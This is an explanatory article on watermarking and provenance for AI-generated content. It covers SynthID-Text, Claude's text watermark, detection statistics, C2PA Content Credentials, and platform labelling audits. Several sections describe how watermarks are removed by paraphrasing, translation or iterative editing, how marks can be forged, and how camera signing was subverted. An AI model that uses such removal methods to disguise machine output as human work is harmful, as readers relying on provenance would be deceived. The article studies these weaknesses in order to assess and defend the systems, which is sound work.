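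The full method has several rounds, each with new scores. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates. Most of the paper's experiments used 30 rounds, which would need over a billion candidates, but software can calculate each token's odds of winning without drawing them all. Thirty rounds made Google's Gemma 7B only 0.57% slower. Later rounds add less to the watermark because earlier ones leave less variety among the candidates. The software also skips the watermark when the last four tokens have already occurred in the same reply, to avoid repeating the same bias.

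The detector averages every token's scores across all rounds. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. In the one-round example, the token that the software writes has an expected score of 0.59.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it found the watermark in 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens and in 56 to 59% of those with 400 tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked texts with a far stricter threshold, but they used an older model, different texts and a watermark that changes the odds of each token. Nemecek and colleagues also used the simplest detector, and the trained one that Google supplies might find more.

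### Facts and code

Watermarks are weak in text where the context allows only one word. Anthropic's example is the sentence "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where the next word has to be "Mathematica". If the model gives that word a probability of 99% and one alternative 1%, two random candidates are nearly always the same, and a tournament between identical candidates adds no watermark signal. One round raises the expected score only from 0.5 to 0.505. That increase is about 1/19 of the increase for "within" and "inside", so a text made up entirely of such choices would have to be roughly 360 times as long to give equally strong evidence.

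Code has the same problem, because a program may stop working if one symbol changes. Nemecek and colleagues had the two models solve 364 programming problems. The detector scored a marked program higher than an unmarked one only 55 to 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Between 25 and 31% of the programs were the same, character for character, with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

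Anthropic acknowledges that code generally carries less of Claude's watermark, although comments allow more freedom in wording. A tax notice falls in between, because the name, the amount and the article of law are fixed but a translator can usually phrase the explanation in several ways. An office that requires its model to follow an approved glossary would also weaken the watermark.

### Effects on quality

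Google tested SynthID-Text on real users before adopting it. It sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and the same number to an unmarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were small enough to be chance.

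In a smaller test, people compared Gemma 7B's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions. Dathathri and colleagues found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality, and published the data so that others could check it.

This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make a chatbot noticeably worse for most users. It is weaker evidence on rare, serious errors, because many users would not notice a wrong article number in a court letter, and a few such errors would not show up in the results from 20 million responses. Google also ran the live test itself and published only the totals.

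Nemecek and colleagues compared marked text with unmarked text and, as a control, compared two unmarked texts that differed only in the random numbers used to write them. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers. On code, it made no measurable difference to Gemma, but the share of Llama's programs that passed their tests fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. Such a drop is possible even if the average over many keys is unchanged, because a developer may use only one key.

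### Claude's text watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text, to comply with the EU AI Act. The method is a version of SynthID-Text. It applies worldwide, and users cannot turn it off. Anthropic has not published settings such as the strength of the watermark or the number of preceding tokens it uses.

By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and all of them carried the text watermark. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes any of three settings from its default:

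- Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. At zero, it always writes the likeliest one and leaves the watermark nothing to decide.
- Top_k limits the choice to a fixed number of the likeliest tokens.
- Top_p limits the choice to the likeliest tokens that together reach a given probability.

The six models are Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. SynthID-Text itself works at any temperature above zero, so the restriction probably comes from how Anthropic runs these models.

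Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no such information either. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a separate key, then identify the customer behind a text by trying each key on it. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but outsiders cannot confirm that it doesn't without auditing how it manages its keys.

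Most people can't test a text for Claude's watermark, because Anthropic gives its detector only to selected organisations (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, therefore looked for signs of the watermark without the key. A published test of this kind found nothing in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Desyatirikov showed on another model how such a test can miss a watermark. The test has the model copy words from the prompt, and if the software doesn't apply the watermark after words it has already seen in the prompt, the test measures unmarked text.

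Desyatirikov then designed a new test in which Claude had to write out a forty-digit number and complete a sentence with one of four fruits, picked at random. Only the last digit of the number varied. If a key and the preceding tokens affect the choice, Claude should pick a particular fruit more often after some final digits, however the sentence begins.

In September, the share of Fable 5.1's replies naming the model's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points between final digits. The share varied by 12 points for Sonnet 5 and 7 points for Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had not yet listed as watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of requests, and refused more often for some digits than others. Under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, the result was inconclusive.

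By November, Anthropic had added both other models to its list. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5 now varied by 47 points, with no refusals, and its preferences followed nearly the same pattern of digits as Fable's. This change is better evidence of a watermark than the size of any one figure, because an unmarked Qwen model had varied by 59 points. Haiku 4.5 still showed little effect, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. Sonnet 5 probably carries the watermark Anthropic describes, though only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

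### What a positive result means

If a detector with Anthropic's key finds the watermark in a letter, Claude probably chose many of the letter's words. So if the office pays an agency for human translation and long passages test positive, the office has good reason to ask how the agency produced them.

A detection does not identify the author. If Claude translates a text that a tax inspector wrote, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose the words. Anthropic says that a detection can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University commentary, gives the example of someone who asks Claude to restructure a document. Claude rewrites the sentences, so the result can carry the watermark even if every idea came from a person. If Claude only adds headings, there may be almost no new text to mark.

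A positive result doesn't show that the letter is correct either. The software favours words by their pseudorandom scores, regardless of accuracy, so a translation with the wrong tax deadline can carry as strong a watermark as a perfect one. The watermark also doesn't show whether the letter is well written, or whether someone used Claude to deceive the reader, to save time or to write in a second language. Someone may also have corrected the deadline by hand later, or introduced the error, without removing enough marked words to affect the result.

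### Why a negative result shows little

A letter without a detectable watermark may be the work of a person. It may also come from another company's model, which has a different key or no watermark, or from a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet started to watermark. Even if a watermarked model wrote the letter, it may be too short or formulaic for the watermark to be detected, or someone may have paraphrased it.

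Nemecek and colleagues' results show that a negative result changes the odds little, even when none of the other explanations applies. Suppose an official receives 200-token letters, half from a watermarked model and half written by people. The detector flags 39% of the watermarked letters and 1% of the others. A positive result raises the chance that a letter came from the model from 50% to about 97.5%, but a negative one lowers it only to about 38% (0.61 / (0.61 + 0.99)). For 400-token letters, a negative result lowers it to about 30%. Anthropic's detector may perform better or worse.

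The office can check its own letters more reliably by storing every translation its model produces and searching this log when someone disputes a letter. Aaronson considered the same solution for OpenAI, but worried that letting outsiders search the log could reveal what other people had used the model for. An office that searches only its own files largely avoids that problem.

### Detectors that judge style

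Programs such as Pangram and GPTZero look for signs of AI writing in the style of a text. Anthropic gives frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and of the word "quietly" as two examples of such signs. These detectors don't need a watermark key or the developer's cooperation, so they can flag text from models that have no watermark.

Style-based detectors can mistake human writing for AI output because people can write like chatbots. Early versions rated parts of the Bible and the American Declaration of Independence as possibly AI-written. OpenAI withdrew its style-based detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Dathathri and colleagues warn that such programs do badly on kinds of text they were not trained on, and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often. This would be a serious problem for a translation office, whose staff often write in a second language.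 A keyed detector is much less likely to make this mistake, because someone who writes like a chatbot will still pick green words only about as often as expected by chance.

Aaronson expected style detectors to keep falling behind language models. Developers train these models to predict what a person would write, so the differences in style should shrink as the models improve. The habits that Anthropic lists suggest that some differences remained in 2026, perhaps because developers also train chatbots to please users. But a user can tell a model to avoid those habits. That instruction would not remove a watermark, because the watermarking software would mark whatever words the model used instead.

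## How watermarks withstand editing, forgery and open models

Telling a model to avoid certain habits of style doesn't remove a watermark, but editing the text afterwards may. A detector's result can also be misleading if someone forged the watermark or nobody applied one.

| Failure | Example at the translation office | What the detector may report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary editing weakens the mark | A lawyer revises a machine translation | No mark on AI text |
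| Someone removes the mark on purpose | An agency sells machine translation as human work | No mark on AI text |
| Someone forges the mark | A rival makes a human translator's letter test positive | A mark on human text |
| Nobody applied a mark | The office runs a downloaded model | No mark on AI text |

### Loss through ordinary editing

The 200-token letter with 130 green tokens scored z = 4.24. If a lawyer's revisions leave a quarter of its tokens green only at the chance rate of 50%, the expected number of green tokens falls to 150 × 0.65 + 50 × 0.5 = 122.5, and z falls to 3.18. This is below the threshold of 4, although an unmarked letter would score 3.18 or higher only about 7 times in 10,000. An 800-token letter with the same proportion of green tokens would still score about 6.4 if a quarter of its tokens were revised in the same way.

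Heavier rewriting makes watermarks harder to detect. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark by Liang and colleagues. In it, the share of texts with a detectable SynthID-Text watermark fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing, and to 23.2% after translation. If the office's model drafts a letter in one language and a person translates it into another, the final letter may well test negative. Detection also depended on which language model wrote the text. Under the same changes, the green-list watermark remained detectable in 85.8% of texts from one model and 33.4% from another.

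*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Goonatilake and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much damage a cryptographic watermark can survive. It treats the watermark as a secret string of symbols hidden in the content. If each symbol has q possible values, no detector can reliably recognise a damaged string once someone can change more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. This holds even if the detector is allowed to wrongly flag a fixed share of random content.

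For a string of zeros and ones, the limit is half, because replacing every bit with the result of a coin toss changes about half of them and leaves no information about the original string. With four possible values, a random replacement matches the original a quarter of the time, so the limit is three quarters. Francati and colleagues also constructed codes that work at every level of damage below these limits, which shows that the limits are exact.

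The limit is measured in hidden symbols, and a small visible change can alter many of them. When the researchers tested a recent image watermark, one simple edit changed about half of the hidden bits and erased the mark, but the picture still looked intact.

### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, consider someone who wants to get rid of the mark. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as the replacement of up to a certain share of the words. Their argument that strong watermarks are impossible runs roughly as follows:

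1. The attacker can judge whether a new output answers the prompt as well as the original did.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality. After enough of these changes, the result could be almost any good answer, whatever the starting text was.
3. Most good answers don't carry the mark, because otherwise the detector would flag too much unmarked work.
4. An attacker who keeps only the changes that preserve quality will therefore end up, with high probability, with an unmarked answer that is as good as the original.

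The first two steps are the assumptions, and the theorem applies to any watermark that meets them. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or which method the developer used.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking whether an answer is good is easier than writing a good one. The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one good answer, but then the developer could not have watermarked that answer.

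The theorem requires the new output to be as good as the original, but not to mean the same thing. A student can replace an essay with a different one that would get the same grade. An agency translating a court letter has much less freedom, because the translation must keep the letter's meaning. The theorem therefore threatens watermarks in translations less than those in essays.

Zhang and colleagues removed three text watermarks from the output of a Llama 2 model. They had GPT-4 compare each result with the original on a scale from −1 (much worse) to +1 (much better), and the average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) call the attack a proof of concept that is neither perfect nor very efficient in *Watermarking in the Sand*, a plainer account of the work. They expect attackers to gain the advantage over time, because better models make it easier to judge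 and revise text but no easier to watermark it. They still see some uses for weak watermarks, such as helping developers avoid accidentally training on AI-generated text.

### How often removal works

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. To test the second, they took pairs of answers to the same prompt and had software revise one answer repeatedly, up to 1,000 times for the smallest edits. They then asked language models which of the two answers the revised text came from. In all 4,555 tests, at least one of the models could tell, so the revisions were still far from producing just any good answer.

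That result shows only that one of the theorem's conditions was not met within the number of edits tried. It does not show that the watermark survived, because a story can keep its plot after losing its watermark.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the first assumption by comparing automated judges' verdicts on 795 edited texts with human verdicts they had collected. The best judge scored 77.4% on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. An attacker who relies on such a judge for hundreds of edits will accept many that make the text worse and reject many acceptable ones.

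The researchers then tried to remove three watermarks, including the green-list one, using seven kinds of automated editing. The attempts succeeded 26% of the time on average. Volunteers compared a sample of the successful results with the originals and judged about 60% of them to be worse. Excluding those lowered the success rate to about 10%.

Results varied widely around these averages. The most successful combination of editing method and watermark removed the mark in 75% of attempts, or 49% after human review, while several never succeeded. A determined attacker would look for the combination that works. If the attacker could have seen the detector's score and stopped at the best moment, the average would have been 36% instead of 26%, so companies have reason to be careful about who can use their detectors.

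This test doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem's conclusion depends on assumptions that mostly didn't hold with the tools of early 2025. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better automated judges could make attacks viable. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the 10% figure may now be too low.

### Watermarks as evidence in court

In July 2026 Tamim and Khan reported much worse results for watermarks. To find out whether a detection would be good enough for a court, they tested three methods: the green-list watermark, Unigram, a variant whose green list never changes, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. They generated 30 short texts with each method and had a small language model reword them repeatedly. They kept a rewording only if software rated it close in meaning to the original and the wording had changed enough.

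This left 846 valid runs. In 646 of them, the detector had already missed the mark in the original text. The other 200 went as follows:

| Watermark | Original texts detected | Runs that began with a detected text | Runs that lost the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 9 of 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 41 | 41 |
| SynthID-Text | 6 of 30 | 59 | 58 |

The 200 runs reworded only 20 different texts, so they are weaker evidence than 200 separate texts would be. For SynthID-Text, "lost" includes cases where the detector answered "uncertain". In about 56 of the 58 losses, the verdict changed from "watermarked" to "uncertain", and in only about two did it change to "not watermarked".

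The loss rate of nearly 100% and the 26% that Harel-Canada and colleagues found come from very different tests.

| | Harel-Canada and colleagues | Tamim and Khan |
|---|---|---|
| Length of text | Longer pieces, such as 500-word news articles | 50 tokens |
| When the mark counts as removed | Its score falls into the normal range for unmarked text | Its score no longer passes the detector's threshold |
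| Check on the result | An automated judge of quality, then human readers | Software that compares meaning, wording and length |

Length probably explains much of the difference. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs at least 40 green tokens (80%) to reach z = 4, while a 200-token text needs 129 (about 65%). Most of the short texts never passed, and one that passed with exactly 40 would fail after losing a single green token. It is easy to push a short text below a strict threshold, but much harder to erase every trace of the mark from a long text while keeping it well written.

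Tamim and Khan judged the watermarks by the Daubert criteria, which US federal courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. All three methods passed on testability and peer review, failed on known error rate and agreed standards for their use, and only partly met the criterion of general acceptance. The error rate is the most serious problem, because it changes with the model, the length of the text and the editing.

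The paper describes a hypothetical defence lawyer who rewords a text that tested positive for a watermark and shows the court that the new version tests negative. This should do little to persuade a judge, because the defence still has to explain why the original tested positive.

The detectors did better at avoiding false positives. The SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 reworded human texts (5.4%), including a sentence commonly used for typing practice, and the other two detectors flagged none of 237. The SynthID-Text errors reflect the test set-up more than SynthID-Text in general. The detector called a text watermarked if its average score was above 0.53, but unmarked text averages about 0.5, and the average varies a lot in short texts. Tamim and Khan did not test the system that Google runs.

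A court could reasonably give weight to a positive result on a long text if the detector's owner had published its error rate on similar texts, but a negative result would show little about whether AI wrote the text.

### Images and sound

Images have much more room for a watermark than text does. A photograph can have millions of pixels. Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that images contain a lot of noise people cannot see, whereas readers tend to notice changes to a sentence. Google's SynthID for images uses one neural network to add a faint pattern to the picture and another to look for it.

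Google's published results for SynthID are very good. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found 99.72% of marked images across 30 kinds of alteration, when set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method found 83.37%. But Google ran the comparison, and a fixed list of alterations tests only what Zhang and colleagues call weak watermarking. Their attack also removed two image watermarks, neither of which was SynthID.

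Outside evidence supports this. The headline of Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) adds that the watermark "doesn't solve AI misinformation". *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, a French article with the same headline, says the mark resists editing and compression particularly well, but is less effective than it could be because platforms' systems don't work well together.

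SynthID has also helped expose a real hoax. In July 2026 a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media, and fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* explains that the mark had survived screenshots and repeated sharing across platforms. Metadata attached to the file would probably have been lost in the process.

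By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio with its SynthID watermark (Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026)). OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images the same month. The broadcasters' association EBU lists ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex among the products whose output carries the mark. Google says Kakao and ElevenLabs have also adopted it, and works with Nvidia to mark video from Nvidia's Cosmos models.

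Sound has proved harder to protect. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine audio watermarks whose code is public against 22 types of distortion, including playing and re-recording the sound and processing it with AI. None of the nine withstood them all. The test did not include Google's audio watermark. Wen and colleagues add that nobody can patch a watermark after release, so a developer who discovers a weakness can improve the mark only on new recordings.

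### Forgery and false accusations

A forger puts a company's watermark on content that its model did not produce. The forgery could discredit a real photograph or make a human translator look dishonest. Tamim and Khan give three possible explanations for a positive result: the model produced the text, a forger added the mark, or the text came from another model that picked up the mark by training on the first model's output.

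Making detection public can make forgery easier. The text watermarks that Google and Anthropic use rely on the same secret key to add and detect the mark, so publishing the key would let anyone produce marked text. Digital signatures avoid this problem by using separate private and public keys.

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) examines whether a watermark could work the same way. It defines a mark as unforgeable if someone who has the public key and can request any number of marked examples still has almost no chance of producing other content that passes the test. Permitted edits of those examples can't count as forgeries, because a robust mark is supposed to survive them, even when an edit changes a deadline.

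The paper proves that a robust, unforgeable and publicly checkable watermark exists if certain components exist. These include a way to summarise content that gives the same summary after mild editing, and a hidden mark with enough room for both that summary and a digital signature. The proof does not supply these components, and building them is the difficulty the title refers to.

Google's image detector has flagged pictures that may be genuine. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in October that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google then updated the detector, which suggests that at least some of the labels were wrong. Nothing indicates that anyone had forged a watermark, and the use of an AI editing tool could also explain a label.

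Even a very low error rate produces many false flags when a detector checks enough images. Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports over a million checks a day across Google's services. If every image were unmarked and the false positive rate were the 0.1% used in Google's published comparison, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 images a day.

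Even when a watermark is reliable, the software that reports the detector's results can fail too. The Intercept (2026) reported contradictory SynthID results for a single image. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that Google's Gemini chatbot, which many people use to check for the mark, mixed up the results for different items in the same conversation. Google fixed that fault within the month.

### Open weights and missing marks

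A watermark detector cannot identify AI-generated content that carries no watermark. SynthID's detector recognises content from Google and its partners, but not from most open-source image generators. Google also deliberately leaves some of its own images unmarked, according to Rijo.

Zhang and colleagues note that developers usually watermark text at the sampling step, where software picks each token, and that the code for this step is not part of the model's weights. Anthropic runs this code on its own servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model does the sampling on their own computer, so the text carries a watermark only if they decide to add one.

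Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to find out what the model does, but the developer can no longer ensure that people can recognise the model's output. Anyone who downloads the model controls how it runs, which lets a laboratory repeat a test exactly but also lets any user leave out the watermark.

Open models also make the debate about removing watermarks less important. The impossibility theorem covers attackers whose own models are weaker than the watermarked one. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that an attacker with an equally good model could ignore the marked text and write a new answer. For a routine tax notice, a small model without a watermark may be good enough.

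One possible answer is to put the watermark in the weights, so that the model produces it whatever sampling code the user runs. Zhang and colleagues list several image watermarks that change the generator itself, either during its initial training or by fine-tuning. A language model can also acquire a watermark accidentally if it is trained on watermarked text from another model.

Anyone with the weights can continue to train them. Tamim and Khan cite experiments in which further training could remove a watermark that one model had picked up from another model's output. Ordinary fine-tuning might weaken a mark even if nobody wants to remove it, because it changes the weights that produce the mark and usually doesn't reward keeping it. The translation office could damage a built-in watermark just by training the model on its archive of approved letters. A developer can measure this risk by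 fine-tuning copies on unrelated data and running the detector on their output, but the result holds only for the kinds of training tested. Even if a mark survived further training, someone could still remove it from the finished text.

An office that wants its AI-generated letters to be recognisable can watermark them itself. Google has released the code for SynthID-Text, so the office could use its own key to add the watermark to an open model's output. It could then recognise a long letter even after light editing. This depends on the user choosing to add the watermark, which an agency that passes off machine translation as human work would not do.

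## Signed origin records for images, audio and video

A newspaper that wants readers to know where a genuine photograph came from can attach that information to the file with Content Credentials, the signed metadata format from the industry coalition C2PA. An agency that hides its use of AI has no reason to mark its output.

### Inside a Content Credential

A white paper by C2PA (2025) describes three parts of a signed origin record. Assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera took a photograph and what an editor changed. The claim lists a hash of each statement, which connects the statements to the signer. The signature exposes any later change to the claim or the statements.

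Every record must contain at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created", "edited" or "published". The other holds a hash of the file's content, like the one that identifies a copy of a model's weights. C2PA calls this a hard binding because it ties the record to one exact file. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, so the chance that a different file has the same one is about 1 in 10^77.

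A hash alone would not stop a forger, who could alter the photograph, compute a new hash and write a new record. But the forger can't sign as the newspaper without its private key. The signer includes a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to a particular publisher, camera or program. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. Software called a validator checks the Content Credential and looks for the authority on a trust list that C2PA maintains.

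### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge and sells it to a news site, and everyone involved uses software that supports the standard.

1. The camera writes its assertions, computes the hash and signs the record with a key stored inside it. According to Nikon's manual, its cameras can record the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer.
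2. The photographer crops and brightens the picture. The camera's hash no longer matches, so the editing program writes a second record with a new hash and a list of the edits. It includes the camera's record as an "ingredient", notes that this record was valid when it arrived, and signs the result with its own key.
3. The news site shrinks the picture to fit its page, then adds and signs a third record in the same way.
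4. The reader's validator recomputes the latest hash, checks the news site's signature and looks up its certificate.

The reader never receives the original pixels, so the validator cannot recompute the camera's hash. It can only show that the editing program checked the camera's record, a limit that C2PA acknowledges in its explainer. A reader who believes the picture came from a camera therefore also relies on the editing program and the news site.

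| What someone does to the published file | What the validator finds | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one pixel | The hash does not match, so the record is invalid | The file changed after the news site signed it, but not where or how |
| Removes the record | No Content Credential | Nothing about where the picture came from |
| Replaces the record with one signed under a homemade certificate | An intact signature from an unknown signer | The file has not changed since that signing, but no trusted authority confirms who signed it |

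Removing a signed origin record takes no skill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload processes strip it automatically.

### What a valid record proves

A valid record from a known signer proves who signed the statements in it and that nobody has since changed the parts of the file that the hash covers. It does not prove that the statements are true or that the scene was real. A photographer could stage a flood, or photograph a screen showing an AI-generated one, and the camera would correctly record that it took a photograph at three o'clock. A news site could sign a false caption. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature cannot reveal events nobody recorded.

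Nikon's first attempt at signing photographs shows that even a signed record that a camera took a picture can be false. On 27 August 2025 the company released an update that let its Z6 III camera add Content Credentials. Eight days later it confirmed a fault, and it suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts how the photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign a picture taken with another camera that had no certificate. Horshack then got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signature was genuine and the picture had not changed since the camera signed it, but the camera had not taken the picture.

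Nikon told customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, and that pictures already signed could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Photographers who had used the camera honestly lost their proof too. Revocation helps only if validators check for it, and PetaPixel found that the available validators did not check by default.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025 in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), an independent security analysis. Months after the revocation, they ran an AI image signed by the camera through two validators that C2PA had accepted as conforming to its standard. One reported the signature as valid and the other as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. Nikon's service was still switched off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced*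 (2026).

Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses. The standard lets a signer leave some data out of the hash, so an attacker could change a photograph's recorded location without invalidating the record. An attacker could also replace the time stamp, which is supposed to show when the signer signed the file. Some records stopped validating when their certificates expired. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

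The researchers advise against relying on Content Credentials yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They found problems in the rules and software around the cryptography, but no fault in the cryptography itself. C2PA can change both the rules and the software, and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. A newspaper can still use a valid record as one piece of evidence, as long as it also asks the photographer where the picture came from.

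### Whether platforms keep and show the records

Even a sound record can't help viewers if a platform removes it before they see the file. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms. The Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers, with a note in a description they had to click to open. The note labeled the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

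One video is a small test, but two audits by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, also found many gaps. For the newest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten AI tools on 21 September 2026 to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted these to four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Test | Platforms | Uploads | Labelled |
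|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 5 | 516 | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | 5 | Over 200 images and videos, posted across the platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 4 | 59 | 36 (61%) |

The tests used different AI tools and platforms, so the rise in the last column is only rough evidence of progress. But every platform except Instagram improved between Indicator's two audits.

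Many of the failures in March happened because platforms checked for different kinds of metadata, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram read the ordinary unsigned metadata that Meta's AI tool attached to its pictures but not Content Credentials, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but recognised only OpenAI's version of the C2PA data and not Google's. A picture could therefore reach a platform with its record intact and still get no label.

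By September, Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, including those from OpenAI and Google. YouTube labelled 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. All seven uploads made with Google's Gemini got a label. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the uploads from OpenAI, although the researchers had found C2PA metadata in OpenAI's output. Both platforms list that metadata among the signals they use.

A platform can also read a record, add its own label and then delete the record, so the next person who receives the file has no record to check. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone. The only ones left were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could still find, most likely the companies' watermarks. Only TikTok consistently attached signed metadata recording its own label.

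Nobody was trying to hide anything in these uploads. The same researchers also examined 400 posts found with search terms such as "war" and "flood". They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and only 14 of those had a platform label. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a platform cannot read a record that the AI tool never wrote or that the person posting the video removed.

### Restoring a lost record

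A watermark can help when the metadata is gone, because it is part of the picture itself. It can hold much less information than a signed record, but that can include a reference number for finding a copy of the record in an online database.

A fingerprint can lead to the same copy without adding anything to the picture. Software calculates it from the picture's general appearance, so similar pictures get similar fingerprints. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Compressing the photograph of the bridge might change two or three of the 64 digits, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 32. The hash in a Content Credential, however, changes completely if a single pixel changes.

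Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, studied how the three methods work together. They did the work at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA. They listed 60 combinations of results that a validator might get for a file that originally had all three, for example a missing record, a readable watermark and a matching fingerprint. Only 20 combinations justified high confidence, and they all came down to two routes:

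1. The file still has its record, the signature is valid and the hash matches.
2. The watermark leads to a stored record, and the hash in that record matches the file.

The second route can still verify a photograph if a platform deletes the metadata but leaves the picture data unchanged. If the platform also compresses the picture, the hash no longer matches. The stored record still suggests where the picture came from, but the validator cannot distinguish harmless compression from a doctored bridge, because either would change the hash. Someone would have to compare the picture with the original to find out which had happened.

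A fingerprint match alone never justifies high confidence, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint. Young and colleagues recommend fingerprints for investigators who can look at both pictures, and would keep uncertain matches out of public checking tools.

A full record also helps when a mark is accurate but misleading. For example, someone who wants to discredit the bridge photograph could use an AI tool to erase one leaf from it. The tool would correctly add a watermark and a record of the edit. A checker that reads only the watermark might report that the picture is AI-modified, and people could dismiss the flood as fake. If the checker also recovers the record, it can show a small copy of the original and the spot where the leaf was.

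### Marking AI content or certifying photographs

Companies can use Content Credentials to mark what AI made or to certify what a camera recorded. Marking AI content requires far fewer people to take part than certifying recordings, because a handful of companies run the most popular generators and can mark every file automatically, without anyone buying a new camera. The mark also gives viewers a direct warning about the content most likely to mislead them.

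A person who wants to deceive has a strong reason to remove the origin record or use a generator that doesn't add one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter removal, a platform would have to treat a missing record as suspicious. Genuine pictures would then need records too, to avoid suspicion.

Certifying photographs reverses the incentive to remove the record, because a photographer who wants to be believed will try to keep it. Certification also helps when someone falsely dismisses a real picture as AI-generated. Young and colleagues argue that a signature on the original is the only trustworthy defence against that accusation, and they want "certifying reality itself" to become a priority.

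But a camera is harder to secure than a company's data centre, because its owner can take it home and tamper with it, as Horshack did. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high confidence in its records unless protected hardware creates and signs them. Current phones are easier to secure than desktop computers, because they can isolate the signing software from other apps and even from the phone's owner.

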